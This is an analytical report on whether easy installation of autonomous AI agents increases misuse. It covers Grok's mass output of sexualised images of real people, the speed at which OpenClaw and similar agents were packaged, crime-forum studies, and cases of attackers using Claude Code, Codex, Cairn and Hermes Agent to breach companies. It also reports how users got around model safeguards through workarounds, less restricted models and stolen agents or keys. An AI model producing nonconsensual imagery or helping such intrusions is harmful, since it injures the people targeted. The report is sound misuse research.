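The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over about 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample (65%) were sexualised, which implies a total of about three million. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. Sampling error is only about 30,000 images either way, so the definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more. The centre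 counted people in swimwear and, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, didn't examine the original photos, the requests or whether anyone had consented. The total therefore includes some images that weren't abusive, such as people's joke pictures of themselves.

The centre's estimate that more than 23,000 of the images showed children is less precise, because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

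On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then didn't respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website. Some countries had banned Grok, and the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) records that some of them lifted their bans because of safety measures.

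The abuse continued at a lower rate. Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and analysed about 50,000 in which it had made an image. About 3% contained sexualised images of real people made without their consent. That is far below the 41% and 65% estimated for early January, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user asked for such an image and Grok complied. They also couldn't see what people made privately in the app. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals.

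Grok's volume far exceeded that of earlier sites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Comparing the totals exaggerates the growth in harm, since an explicit video is usually worse than a picture of someone in a bikini. But Grok posted its pictures in public, often where the target and people who knew her would see them.

### When more users means more harm

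Packaging mostly attracts people who weren't committed enough to use the difficult version, so the number of users will often grow faster than the harm. In the invented example from the second section, 10,000 misusers did 78,000 units of harm without friction, and 9,000 of them were casual misusers who did one unit each. Suppose an easy version and a craze increase the number of casual misusers tenfold, to 90,000, and attract nobody else. The total number of misusers rises about ninefold, to 91,000, but harm only roughly doubles, to 159,000 units.

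That calculation assumes that casual misusers remain much less harmful than the others, which depends on how much of the job the software does. Someone who rented a ready-made copy of Zeus still had to turn stolen logins into money without being caught, while someone who used Grok to humiliate a classmate had nothing left to do once the picture appeared. Packaged agents will be more dangerous in novices' hands for tasks that the agent can complete by itself.

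Who runs the easy version also matters. X could reduce abuse within days because every request went through its own computers. Booter operators had the same control over their services but made their money from attacks, so they reopened after police shut them down. Nobody could recall the leaked Zeus code or the copies of Firesheep that people had downloaded. A company that hosts an agent and wants to prevent misuse can likewise tighten the rules after trouble starts, but the developers of an open-source agent with a one-click installer can't.

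## How quickly did autonomous agents become easy to install?

About twelve weeks after OpenClaw's first release, a novice could start a version of it in a browser. About nine months after the first release, Meta launched a personal agent that needed no installation, and more than ten million people in the United States and Canada soon set up accounts. Setup difficulty therefore kept beginners from using this kind of agent for a few months at most. In China, people could start even sooner by paying $14 to $72 for help.

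### Auto-GPT in a browser

Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent that ran on OpenAI's models, came out on 30 March 2023. Users had to download its code, run it from a command line and supply an API key. Cheung (2023), in *How to access AutoGPT in your browser*, called this "a little complicated for non-developers" and recommended Godmode, a website that offered a similar agent. Godmode launched on 14 April, fifteen days after Auto-GPT, according to Product Hunt (*Godmode*, 2023). Product Hunt listed another browser version, AgentGPT, four days later (*AgentGPT*, 2023).

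The browser versions removed only part of the difficulty. Gizmodo found that AgentGPT gave users little control over the agent, that its demo shut itself off after a while, and that it asked for an OpenAI API key, which OpenAI tells customers not to share. Auto-GPT often got stuck and rarely finished anything complicated, so a fraudster had little reason to install either program. How long it takes for agents that work to become easy to install matters more for misuse.

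### OpenClaw's first four months

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released the agent OpenClaw, then called Clawd, on 24 November 2025, according to its encyclopaedia entry. On the OpenClaw site, Steinberger also dates the release to November and says the agent began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". Developers and hobbyists adopted it first. It became widely popular in late January 2026, by which time the site had drawn two million visitors in a single week.

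Companies that rent out servers responded within days. Tencent Cloud's *Deploy OpenClaw(Clawdbot) & Get Lighthouse Server Vouchers* advertised one-click deployment in a promotion that began on 27 January. When customers rented a server, they chose an image (a ready-made copy of a system) with OpenClaw already installed. DigitalOcean had a similar offer by 29 January, when *How to Run OpenClaw with DigitalOcean's One-Click Deploy* (Dugan, 2026) came out. On the same day, Cloudflare's *Introducing Moltworker* (2026) offered another way to run the agent without buying a Mac mini, a small desktop computer that many early users bought to run it.

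"One-click" installation took more than one click. DigitalOcean told customers to wait for the server and then connect to it remotely, and warned that the dashboard might show the server as ready before it could accept a connection. Tencent's customers also had to log in to the server to finish. With the server images, people didn't have to prepare a server or install the runtime themselves, but a beginner could still get stuck.

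The first version that clearly suited beginners was probably Kimi Claw, from the Chinese AI company Moonshot. The company announced the launch on 15 February, 83 days after OpenClaw's release, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy. According to Kimi (2026), the user opened a web page, clicked "Create", and about a minute later had a working agent with a model already configured. The user needed a paid membership but didn't have to use a command line or supply an API key.

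Some easy-to-install versions were only announcements. In the same month, ai.com advertised a version of OpenClaw that required no technical skills, but Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a name, and thought it looked like "vaporware".

Chinese companies then released several easy-to-install versions of OpenClaw in March. Zhang's *Zhipu, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Giants Launch OpenClaw Versions* reports that ByteDance launched ArkClaw, which ran in a browser, on 9 March. The next day Zhipu launched AutoClaw, which installed OpenClaw on the user's own computer with more than 50 skills and worked with several companies' models. Zhipu claimed that installing it was as simple as downloading an ordinary app, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants* (2026). Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions,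 Fears in China* (2026) also reports a web version from Baidu and a phone app from Alibaba, JVS Claw, for people who can't code.

Tencent's products are harder to date. EyeShenzhen (2026) reported that its desktop agent, WorkBuddy, was available to download from 9 March. But *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products* (Sun, 2026) reports that Tencent built WorkBuddy on its own technology, so it was a competitor to OpenClaw rather than a packaged version of it. Tencent did package OpenClaw in QClaw, which let people control the agent through the messaging app WeChat. Some accounts say QClaw launched on 9 March, but *Tencent tests QClaw to ride global OpenClaw wave* (CnTechPost, 2026) describes it as still in internal testing that day.

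On 24 March, Hostinger's *One-click AI agents* (2026) announced a hosted version of OpenClaw that came with credits for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so customers no longer needed an account with any of those companies. Four months after OpenClaw's release, anyone willing to pay a host could skip most of the steps of a first installation.

### Why so many companies did this work

OpenClaw was difficult to install, which gave companies a reason to package it. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) explains that Tencent and ByteDance offered free installation and tutorials to attract customers for their servers. Customers pay for a rented server every month, so a company can afford to do the setup once for free. By March, more than 100,000 customers had used Tencent's small-server product to deploy OpenClaw, according to Caixin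 (2026).

Because OpenClaw is open source, none of these companies needed Steinberger's help. Packaging it was also cheap enough for the United Nations University (UNU), which wasn't selling servers. UNU's *Multi-User OpenClaw* describes a system that the university's computing centre built around OpenClaw without changing its code. People sign in with an existing work or Google account and get their own agent within about a minute. Running the system for 300 to 400 registered users costs less than $450 a month, or at most $1.50 each. Most users are idle at any moment, and the system shuts down their agents until they return.

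### What people in China paid to skip the installation

People can go on struggling with a hard version of an agent for some time after an easy one exists. On 6 March 2026, nearly a thousand people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen so that engineers could install OpenClaw on their laptops for free, even though the easier Kimi Claw had been available for almost three weeks. Some may not have heard of Kimi Claw, and others may have wanted to avoid its membership fee or to keep the agent on their own computer.

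People varied widely in their ability to install an agent. jeffxiong's *Raising Claws* describes a lawyer who needed seven hours over two attempts to get OpenClaw running, and a twelve-year-old who did it in 45 minutes. A 29-year-old content marketer never managed it and switched to a packaged version from the internet company NetEase Youdao. The marketer is a clear example of suppressed demand, someone who wanted an agent but couldn't get one running until it came packaged.

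The queue is weaker evidence of suppressed demand. Gordon describes students, retirees and office workers, but Sun describes developers and AI enthusiasts, many of whom could presumably have installed OpenClaw themselves and may have come for the event. The craze was also only weeks old. Social media was full of promises that OpenClaw would change people's working lives, and local governments were offering subsidies to businesses that used it. Many people in the queue may have first wanted an agent only a few days earlier, in which case setup friction hadn't been holding them back since November.

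Some people also stopped using agents after installing them. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reports that many users lost enthusiasm within a month because the agent took too much time and money. One technology blogger said a cheap Chinese model cost 30 to 80 yuan ($4 to $12) a month, barely enough to keep an agent running, while the best models cost hundreds of yuan a day. Some beginners paid to have OpenClaw removed. Similarly, many students in the Beijing experiment never used the free VPN access they were given.

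The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* cites an estimate of 85,000 active OpenClaw installations in China in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States. China had more versions that were easy to install and more people selling help with setup, which probably contributed to the difference. The subsidies, a bigger craze and much cheaper models may also have contributed. The estimate for China must miss some installations or exclude inactive ones, since it is lower than the number of customers Tencent alone reported.

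Prices for installation help are more informative than the queue because they quantify the obstacle. City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China* reported that installers charged about 300 yuan ($43) for remote help and 500 yuan ($72) for a home visit, with some sessions costing 1,000 yuan. jeffxiong found remote help for as little as 100 yuan ($14). One customer in Beijing paid 499 yuan for a visit that included connecting the agent to a workplace app and a code-hosting service, plus a month of model use.

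For people who paid 500 yuan, avoiding the installation was worth at least that much. For people who could have paid but didn't, the obstacle was worth *at most* that much, since they could have bought their way past it. Let *e* be the cost of the effort of installing the agent alone and *p* the price of having someone else do it. The setup friction *f* in the threshold model is then the smaller of the two:

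*f* = min(*e*, *p*).

The lawyer spent seven hours on setup. Paying 500 yuan for a visit would have been better for anyone who valued an hour at more than about 71 yuan ($10). With remote help at 100 yuan, the threshold falls to about 14 yuan ($2) an hour. So in March, someone in a large Chinese city could pay roughly $14 to $72 to get past the setup friction, however bad they were with computers.

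That is a trivial expense for a fraudster, and an installer has no obvious way to recognise one, because fraudsters and office workers ask for the same thing. A cautious criminal may still not want a stranger near the computer. The price also doesn't cover most of the accounts a particular fraud would need. A home visit would probably cost more outside China, although installers can sell remote help to customers in any country.

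The installer who visited the Beijing customer had no technical background. He began after seeing other people's advertisements and was soon getting several orders a day. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Beijing programmer whose sideline grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks. If people can learn to install OpenClaw well enough to charge for it after a few days, beginners mostly lack familiarity, which spreads quickly.

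### Agents that need no installation

Meta's Muse is a personal agent that people can use by setting up an account. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta launched it in August 2026 and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reports that reaching this number took a month and a half, which would put the start in early September. The dates differ slightly, but either puts Muse about nine months after OpenClaw.

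Ten million is about 75 times the combined number of active OpenClaw installations in China and the United States in mid-March. Ease of use can't explain the whole difference, because the OpenClaw estimate counts only active installations, while some people who set up a Muse account will have tried it once and left. Meta's apps also have 3.64 billion daily users, so Meta could tell far more people about its agent than Steinberger could.

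Meta has good reason to keep setup easy. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Meta would then lose potential fees whenever someone gives up during setup. People were already buying enough through Muse that Zuckerberg had to ask Stripe, the payments company, to raise credit limits.

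OpenAI announced its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, describes them as a rival to Muse. Each Dot gets its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, so the user has no machine to prepare. At first only people on more expensive subscriptions could use them. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, reports that OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month tier on 2 December. The company credited improved efficiency for the change, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. The main obstacle to using Dots had been the price, which fell sharply after nine weeks.

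Muse and Dots have no packaging lag of their own, because novices could use their first public versions. It is more useful to measure from the release of the first similar agent that was hard to set up. The table therefore includes similar products from other companies, and the figures in brackets count from the release of the agent named in the first column. A mass consumer version here means one that a very large company offers to the general public, however many people use it.

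| Agent | First public release | First one-click or hosted version | First version a novice could start | First mass consumer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 30 March 2023 | Godmode, 14 April 2023 (15 days) | Godmode, 14 April 2023 (15 days) | ChatGPT agent, a similar product, July 2025 (27 months) |
| OpenClaw | 24 November 2025 | Tencent Cloud server image, by 27 January 2026 (64 days) | Kimi Claw, 15 February 2026 (83 days) | China: JVS Claw, March 2026 (under 4 months). US and Canada: Muse, a similar product, August 2026 (about 9 months) |
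| Muse | August 2026 | At release | At release | At release |
| Dots | 29 September 2026 | At release | At release | $20 tier, 2 December 2026 (64 days) |

Some of these dates are approximate. Tencent's page gives the start of its promotion, so the server image may be slightly older. Calling Godmode a novice version is generous, because the browser agents of 2023 could do so little. The Council on Foreign Relations calls ChatGPT agent "underwhelming", and the 27 months before its release probably reflect how long it took to make agents useful more than how hard they were to package.

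### When AI does the installing

Packaging makes one tool at a time easy to install, and someone has to decide that the tool is worth the effort. The second way to remove setup friction is to have an AI system follow the installation instructions. It reads the documentation, runs commands, and tries something else when it gets an error. This could make almost any tool easier to install, including those that no company has packaged.

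Several companies already sell something like this. Tencent Cloud offers an AI assistant that can install OpenClaw on a server the customer already rents, without wiping the data there. Hostinger's assistant, Kodee, can carry out more than 350 administrative actions that customers request in their own words. Kimi Claw has a button that attempts to repair a broken agent. The companies advertise what these tools can do but not how often they succeed.

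*EnvBench*, a 2025 benchmark from JetBrains Research, tests whether a model can install everything needed by each of 994 real software projects. An automatic check then looks for missing components in the Python projects and tries to compile the Java and Kotlin ones. The best system in the original study succeeded on about 7% of the Python projects and 29% of the Java and Kotlin projects.

*SetupBench*, which Microsoft researchers also released in 2025, is closer to what a beginner with a new server faces. Each of its 93 tasks starts from a bare Linux machine. The agent may have to install a project's dependencies, configure a database or get several services running together. A final command then tests whether the result works. Depending on the model it used, the coding agent OpenHands completed 39% to 57% of the project installations and 20% to 53% of the database tasks. Some of its installations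 failed because the changes disappeared when the session ended, so the next user would have found the tools missing.

These scores are now a poor guide because the studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmarks were also harder in one respect than installing OpenClaw, which has its own installer and many users who have asked about every common error online. In early 2026, coding agents were already helping Shapira and colleagues fix problems with OpenClaw, and current agents would probably do better.

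The benchmarks don't require the agent to open an email account, enter a card number or approve a login on somebody's phone, though. An AI assistant can explain these steps, but the user must often still carry them out. Using an AI to install an agent therefore removes most of the technical work but much less of the work of getting accounts.

An AI that installs agents may not prevent misuse even if it refuses harmful requests, because a request to set up an agent looks the same whatever the person plans to do with it. A human installer has the same problem. Someone planning fraud could ask a coding agent they already have to install a second agent that runs on an open-weight model, and would need to mention the fraud only to the second agent.

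### Is the lag shrinking?

Autonomous agents became easy to install much faster than older abusable software did. The packaging lag was about seven years for Firesheep, four for Zeus and perhaps a decade for booters, compared with 15 days for Auto-GPT and 83 days for OpenClaw. The lag grew between the two agents, but two cases are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and Auto-GPT may not count because it barely worked.

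The lag also depends on whether it is measured from an agent's release or from when it became popular. OpenClaw spent its first two months mostly among developers and hobbyists. Once it became popular in late January, one-click servers appeared within days and a browser version within about three weeks. Godmode likewise arrived while Auto-GPT was getting heavy coverage in the technology press. Companies seem to offer easier versions of an agent soon after they notice that people want it, so how long setup stays difficult depends largely on how long the agent stays obscure.

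This biases the table, which includes only agents that became famous. Suppose twenty open-source agents come out in the same month. One becomes popular and gets an easy-to-install version after twelve weeks, and nobody ever packages the other nineteen. A table of famous agents would show a lag of twelve weeks, although nineteen of the twenty stayed hard to install.

This bias matters less for misuse, however, because a person who wants to send scam messages needs only one easily installed agent that can do the job. The relevant lag is therefore the shortest one among capable agents, which is likely to be found among the famous ones.

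An easily installed agent is useful for misuse only if it will carry out the task. Kimi Claw's host can block misuse, but AutoClaw, released 23 days after Kimi Claw, runs on the user's own computer and offers a choice of models. Even by this stricter test, beginners had to wait only about fifteen weeks after OpenClaw's release for a suitable agent, or about six weeks after OpenClaw became popular.

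The next capable agent may become easy to install sooner than that. If a large company makes it, it may be easy to use from the first day, as Muse was. If a hobbyist makes it, beginners may be able to ask an AI system to install it before any company has packaged it. In that case, even the nineteen obscure agents would no longer be hard to install.

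## Did setup difficulty hold back the people who have misused agents?

Setup difficulty doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for anyone whose misuse of agents security researchers have described in detail. A man they call low-skilled broke into at least 14 companies with an agent he had copied from a software developer. Someone else attacked more than 1,200 websites for a few thousand dollars and got into more than 100 companies. But these people all had a working agent, and anyone who gave up during installation left no attacks to find. The records therefore show that some people got through setup, but not how many it stopped.

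### What newcomers on crime forums got out of AI

Cybercrime forums are one of the few places where people who want to misuse AI also discuss their failures. Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from a plain description). They kept 97,895 threads, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025.

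The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 600 from random samples and used an open-weight model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. The model's picks were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues warn that on their own they would have been "wholly misleading". They were mostly about coding with AI because they had been selected for that. In the random samples, such discussions were rare and other uses of AI were much more common.

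Newcomers to crime gained little from chatbots. Many asked for free access to ones that sellers advertised as unrestricted, and some enjoyed getting them to talk about illegal things. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. Beginners at programming didn't know what to ask for or how to spot mistakes ("you won't know what part of the code broke," one forum member wrote), while people who could already program saved time on ordinary tasks.

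Beginners also had an easier option in the ready-made scripts that forum members sell or give away, which work without AI. In the threshold model, *v* is then only what AI adds to those scripts. If that is close to zero, making AI easier to set up won't persuade many people to use it.

Hughes and colleagues later added posts up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. People who used agents mostly used them for dull administrative work and for running bots. Many announced that they had finished a program with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

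Forum members asked for cheap accounts and for ways around the models' restrictions. Hughes and colleagues don't report similar demand for help installing agents, and they describe automation tools as "apparently easy to deploy" but hard to manage at scale. By contrast, beginners on the older forums that discussed Zeus asked how to configure it. Difficulty installing agents therefore probably wasn't what held most forum members back. But the researchers weren't specifically looking for installation problems, and people who join hacking forums are probably better with computers than most.

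### How much safeguards slowed them down

The same forums provide some of the best evidence that model safeguards, such as refusals and account bans, hinder misuse. Early on, members easily found ways around the restrictions on mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that workarounds had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models but found them slower, less capable and demanding on hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse at scale more expensive, even though people can get around any particular one.

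Hughes and colleagues also point to a market in forbidden images, where one seller in 2023 offered fake nudes of any woman for $1 each. Few people would pay even that much if every mainstream chatbot made such pictures for free, so the chatbots' safeguards must have been stopping some people. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work, much as the fees of OpenClaw installers show what people will pay to avoid a difficult setup. But at $1 an image, the safeguards were a tiny obstacle for anyone who found a seller.

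This evidence is mostly complaints, and people with a working method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The archive also leaves out invitation-only groups, where more serious criminals may talk. Hughes and colleagues don't think safeguards can deter motivated attackers, and the cases below support that view.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to match what the user did to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the 832 are not a random sample of banned accounts, let alone of people who misuse AI.

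About 80% of these users had misused Claude Code, so most of them had got a coding agent running. This doesn't show that installation was easy, because people who failed to install Claude Code couldn't have been banned for misusing it. Claude Code users may also have been more likely to end up in the sample, because agents leave a detailed record of what they do. Guru and colleagues don't say what share of ordinary customers use Claude Code, so we can't tell whether 80% is unusually high.

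Each account received a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intentions, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts and the tools they used.

People who used only the ordinary chatbot scored about as high as people who used Claude Code, even though the scoring gives extra points for using Claude Code, which can automate an attack. Either those points are too few to matter, or the chatbot users scored higher on everything else. If the scores measure danger fairly, someone who can't install an agent and uses a chatbot instead may do about as much harm, so setup friction would prevent less harm than it seems to. But the sample includes only chatbot users whose activity Anthropic noticed and could document, and they may be unusually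 dangerous.

Skill was also a weak predictor of the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%. Easier installation is unlikely to explain the rise, because it should mainly attract people with little to gain, many of whom would probably score low. Guru and colleagues suggest that more users, including some with little skill, wanted help inside networks they had already broken into. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. More capable models may also have contributed.

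### A man who copied his agent from someone else

In early 2026 an attacker put Claude Code and Codex on a stranger's server. The owner found out and gave the attacker's files to OALABS, a security research group. The group's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions and the breach of at least 14 companies.

The attacker often gave vague instructions and left the agent to work out the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. He was also careless about hiding his identity, and once asked the agent to help edit a CV that included his full name. Safeguards blocked something only ten times in all the sessions, although he was using models at least a generation behind the best available.

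The attacker copied this installation of Claude Code from a software developer's server, which he broke into in February 2026, instead of setting it up himself. He had also stored other people's copies, so he seems to have made a habit of stealing agents.

Theft is a third way past setup friction, besides doing the installation (at a cost of *e*) or paying someone else to do it (*p*). If *t* is the cost of stealing a working copy, then

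*f* = min(*e*, *p*, *t*).

For most people, *t* is much larger than *e*, because breaking into a server is harder than pasting an installation command. Someone who could break in could probably have installed Claude Code too. He may have preferred stolen copies because someone else was paying for them, or because they hid his identity. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys, which are also billed to someone else. For people like these, having to use an account in their own name may be a bigger obstacle than setup.

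The logs don't show whether the OALABS attacker made any money. Most of the blocked requests came when he was trying to work out how to profit from the stolen data.

### More than 100 companies at about $50 each

Cairn is a free, open-source harness that directs several agents towards a goal the user describes. Security professionals can use it for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems. In *Inside Cairn*, a report by the security company NorForge, Snorre (2026) identified more than 20 probably malicious Cairn control panels that anyone could open on the web. Fourteen of them seemed to belong to the same Chinese-speaking operation and contained more than 1,100 attack projects.

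Colliander (2026), in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, attributes the campaign to one person. The campaign began on 25 September 2026, and in less than a month the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, for about $50 per successful break-in.

Taken at face value, these figures mean that about one attempt in twelve succeeded. The true rate could differ, because a company may own several of the sites and some attempts may not have finished. The reported costs are consistent with each other. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts the cost at about $5 per project, which comes to about $6,000 for 1,200 projects, or about $60 per company breached. That total fits the "few thousand dollars" in the headline of iTnews' *How one hacker used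 AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026).

Snorre doesn't describe this operator as a novice. The tasks seem to have come from an automated system that had already screened the targets. Whoever set up that system was probably a competent programmer, although an agent could have written much of the code. Leaving the control panels open was careless, but Cairn doesn't require a login by default.

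Cairn itself seems fairly easy for a programmer to start. The developer slabb ran it in four commands, without an API key and with its attack mode switched off (*The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, 2026). A real attack would also need access to a model and probably a rented server.

Others have misused Cairn too. SecurityWeek's *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (2026) counts at least three groups or individuals. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes a case that Amazon investigated. The operator gave the agents a list of university computers and told them to get in. The agents failed for nearly a day, then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to break in. The operator stepped in for only one later session. The case shows how much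 the agents could do on their own, but it reveals little about the operator's skill, because an expert might have given the same short instructions.

### A skilled operator whose agent failed

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the clearest example of a skilled misuser. The operator, who lives in China and calls himself a security researcher, ran an open-source harness called Hermes Agent with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He had written some of his own add-ons and maintained a service that collected news about software flaws, so installing an agent can't have been much of an obstacle.

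In a session from May 2026, his agent chose targets and tried to break in without further instructions, but it failed every time. He did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. He went after more than 460 targets in total, so about 3% of his attempts are known to have succeeded, though he had deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 could examine it.

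Unit 42 attributes the agent's failures to how the targets had set up their software. For example, some required a login where the attack needed open access. Unit 42 also thinks that safeguards on other models probably pushed him towards DeepSeek, which had fewer restrictions. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account that it believes was connected to the campaign. We can't tell whether switching models prevented any harm, because a better model might also have failed against the same targets.

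The low-skilled man in the OALABS case breached at least 14 companies with his agents, while this expert's agent breached none. This doesn't mean skill is useless, because the two men used different models against different targets. The evidence is also uneven, since OALABS had more than 1,000 sessions to examine and Unit 42's account of the autonomous attacks comes from one session.

### What "low-skill" means

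Hughes and colleagues found that novices gained little from AI, while OALABS found a novice who breached 14 companies. Timing explains only part of the difference. The main forum sample ends in December 2025, about two months before the attacker copied the developer's agent, and the largest Cairn campaign began after the updated sample ended in July 2026. Models improved throughout this period, but beginners in the updated sample were still struggling.

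Both findings could also be right, because the forum study describes how newcomers usually fare and the OALABS logs show what one person managed to do. Thousands of novices could fail for each one who succeeds. Those few successes could still matter a great deal if, as in the earlier invented example, a few misusers do most of the harm.

"Low-skill" also has several meanings. Hughes and colleagues mostly use it for newcomers who can't write or check code. Guru and colleagues rely on Claude's assessment of a user's prompts and tools. OALABS judged the skill of the attacker it studied partly by how vague his prompts were. Prompts are becoming a worse guide to skill, because experts can also be vague when the agent is good enough. Anthropic now considers an attack's sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind it. The OALABS attacker's carelessness with his CV is better evidence of inexperience,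 but it mainly shows that he was inexperienced at hiding his identity.

None of these definitions describes someone who would struggle to install an agent. The OALABS attacker may have known little about hacking, but he worked on remote servers and moved programs between them. The lawyer who needed seven hours to install OpenClaw lacked skills much more basic than hacking. Setup friction mainly stops people like the lawyer, and none of the detailed cases involves anyone like that.

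### The people who never appear in the records

Suppose *N* people set out to misuse an agent. Let *s* be the share who give up during setup, *b* the share of the rest whom later obstacles stop, and *d* the share of successful misusers whom researchers detect. The number of known cases is then

*N*(1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)*d*.

We can't work out *s* by counting cases, because very different values of *s* can produce the same count. If 1,000 people try to misuse agents and 100 of them (10%) give up during setup, 900 remain. The same number remain if 9,000 try and 8,100 (90%) give up. If later obstacles stop none of those 900 and researchers detect one in ten, they find 90 cases in both situations.

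Studying the known misusers more closely doesn't show whether setup difficulty stopped other people. Even if they all found installation easy, it could be easy for everyone, or it could have stopped everyone who found it hard.

Careful attackers are also less likely to appear in this research, because much of it depends on attackers' mistakes. OALABS got its logs because the attacker left them on a stranger's server. NorForge and Amazon found operators' unprotected control panels, and the operator Unit 42 described was exposed when his own agent made his files public. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* relies on prompt logs that attackers left behind by mistake. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these logs came from hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models. If careful attackers also tend to be more skilled, this research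 exaggerates the share of misusers who are novices. Anthropic's sample has a different gap, since the company can't see people who run an open-weight model at home.

We would learn more from a before-and-after comparison. Rollins could make one for the Kia videos because the police had counted car thefts for years. Nobody has counted agent misuse as consistently. Models were also improving while agents became easier to install, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

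The forum study comes closest to such a comparison. Beginners could start OpenClaw in a browser from February 2026, and the updated sample continues for almost five months after that. If difficult installation had held back many capable misusers on these forums, some of them should have started reporting success. Hughes and colleagues instead found newcomers complaining about poor results. This is weak evidence that *s* was small among forum members, or that later obstacles stopped most of the people who could start only because setup had become easier. We can infer little from it about people who don't use such forums, including someone who wants to harass a former partner.

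### Which obstacle mattered most

An obstacle is binding if removing it would have changed the outcome. The last column of the table shows the most likely binding obstacle in each case.

| Source | Skill | How they got the AI | Outcome | Probable binding obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, newcomers | Little programming knowledge | Asked for free or cheap accounts | Few signs of success | Lack of knowledge, then difficulty making money |
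| Guru and colleagues | Mixed | About 80% used Claude Code | Anthropic banned them | Detection by the provider |
| OALABS | Low, at least in hacking | Copied a developer's agent | At least 14 companies breached | Making money from the data |
| Snorre, largest operation | Probably competent | Used free software | More than 100 companies breached | Websites' defences |
| Zorz | Unclear | Used free software | Broke into a university's systems | Universities' defences, for nearly a day |
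| Unit 42 | High | Customised free software | Agent failed, attacks by hand succeeded | Targets' settings |

Installation isn't in the last column, and making it much harder probably wouldn't have changed most of these outcomes. The first section estimated that preparing an agent for a real job costs about $250. Spread over the 1,200 websites in the largest Cairn operation, that is 21 cents each, compared with about $5 to run each attack. If setup had been ten times as expensive, the total cost per company breached would have risen from about $63 to $85, which wouldn't deter someone who expects to make thousands of dollars from a hacked online shop.

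The calculation is very different for someone who wants to break into one particular website. With a one-in-twelve chance of success, and ignoring the risk of arrest, spending $250 on setup and $5 on the attack makes sense only if success is worth more than $3,060. If setup were free, the threshold would be $60. Setup friction hardly affects someone who attacks thousands of websites, but it could deter many people with a single target and a modest grudge. If that friction disappears, more of them may try, but most will fail unless agents improve or the targets are poorly defended.

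## Does difficult setup make installed agents less secure?

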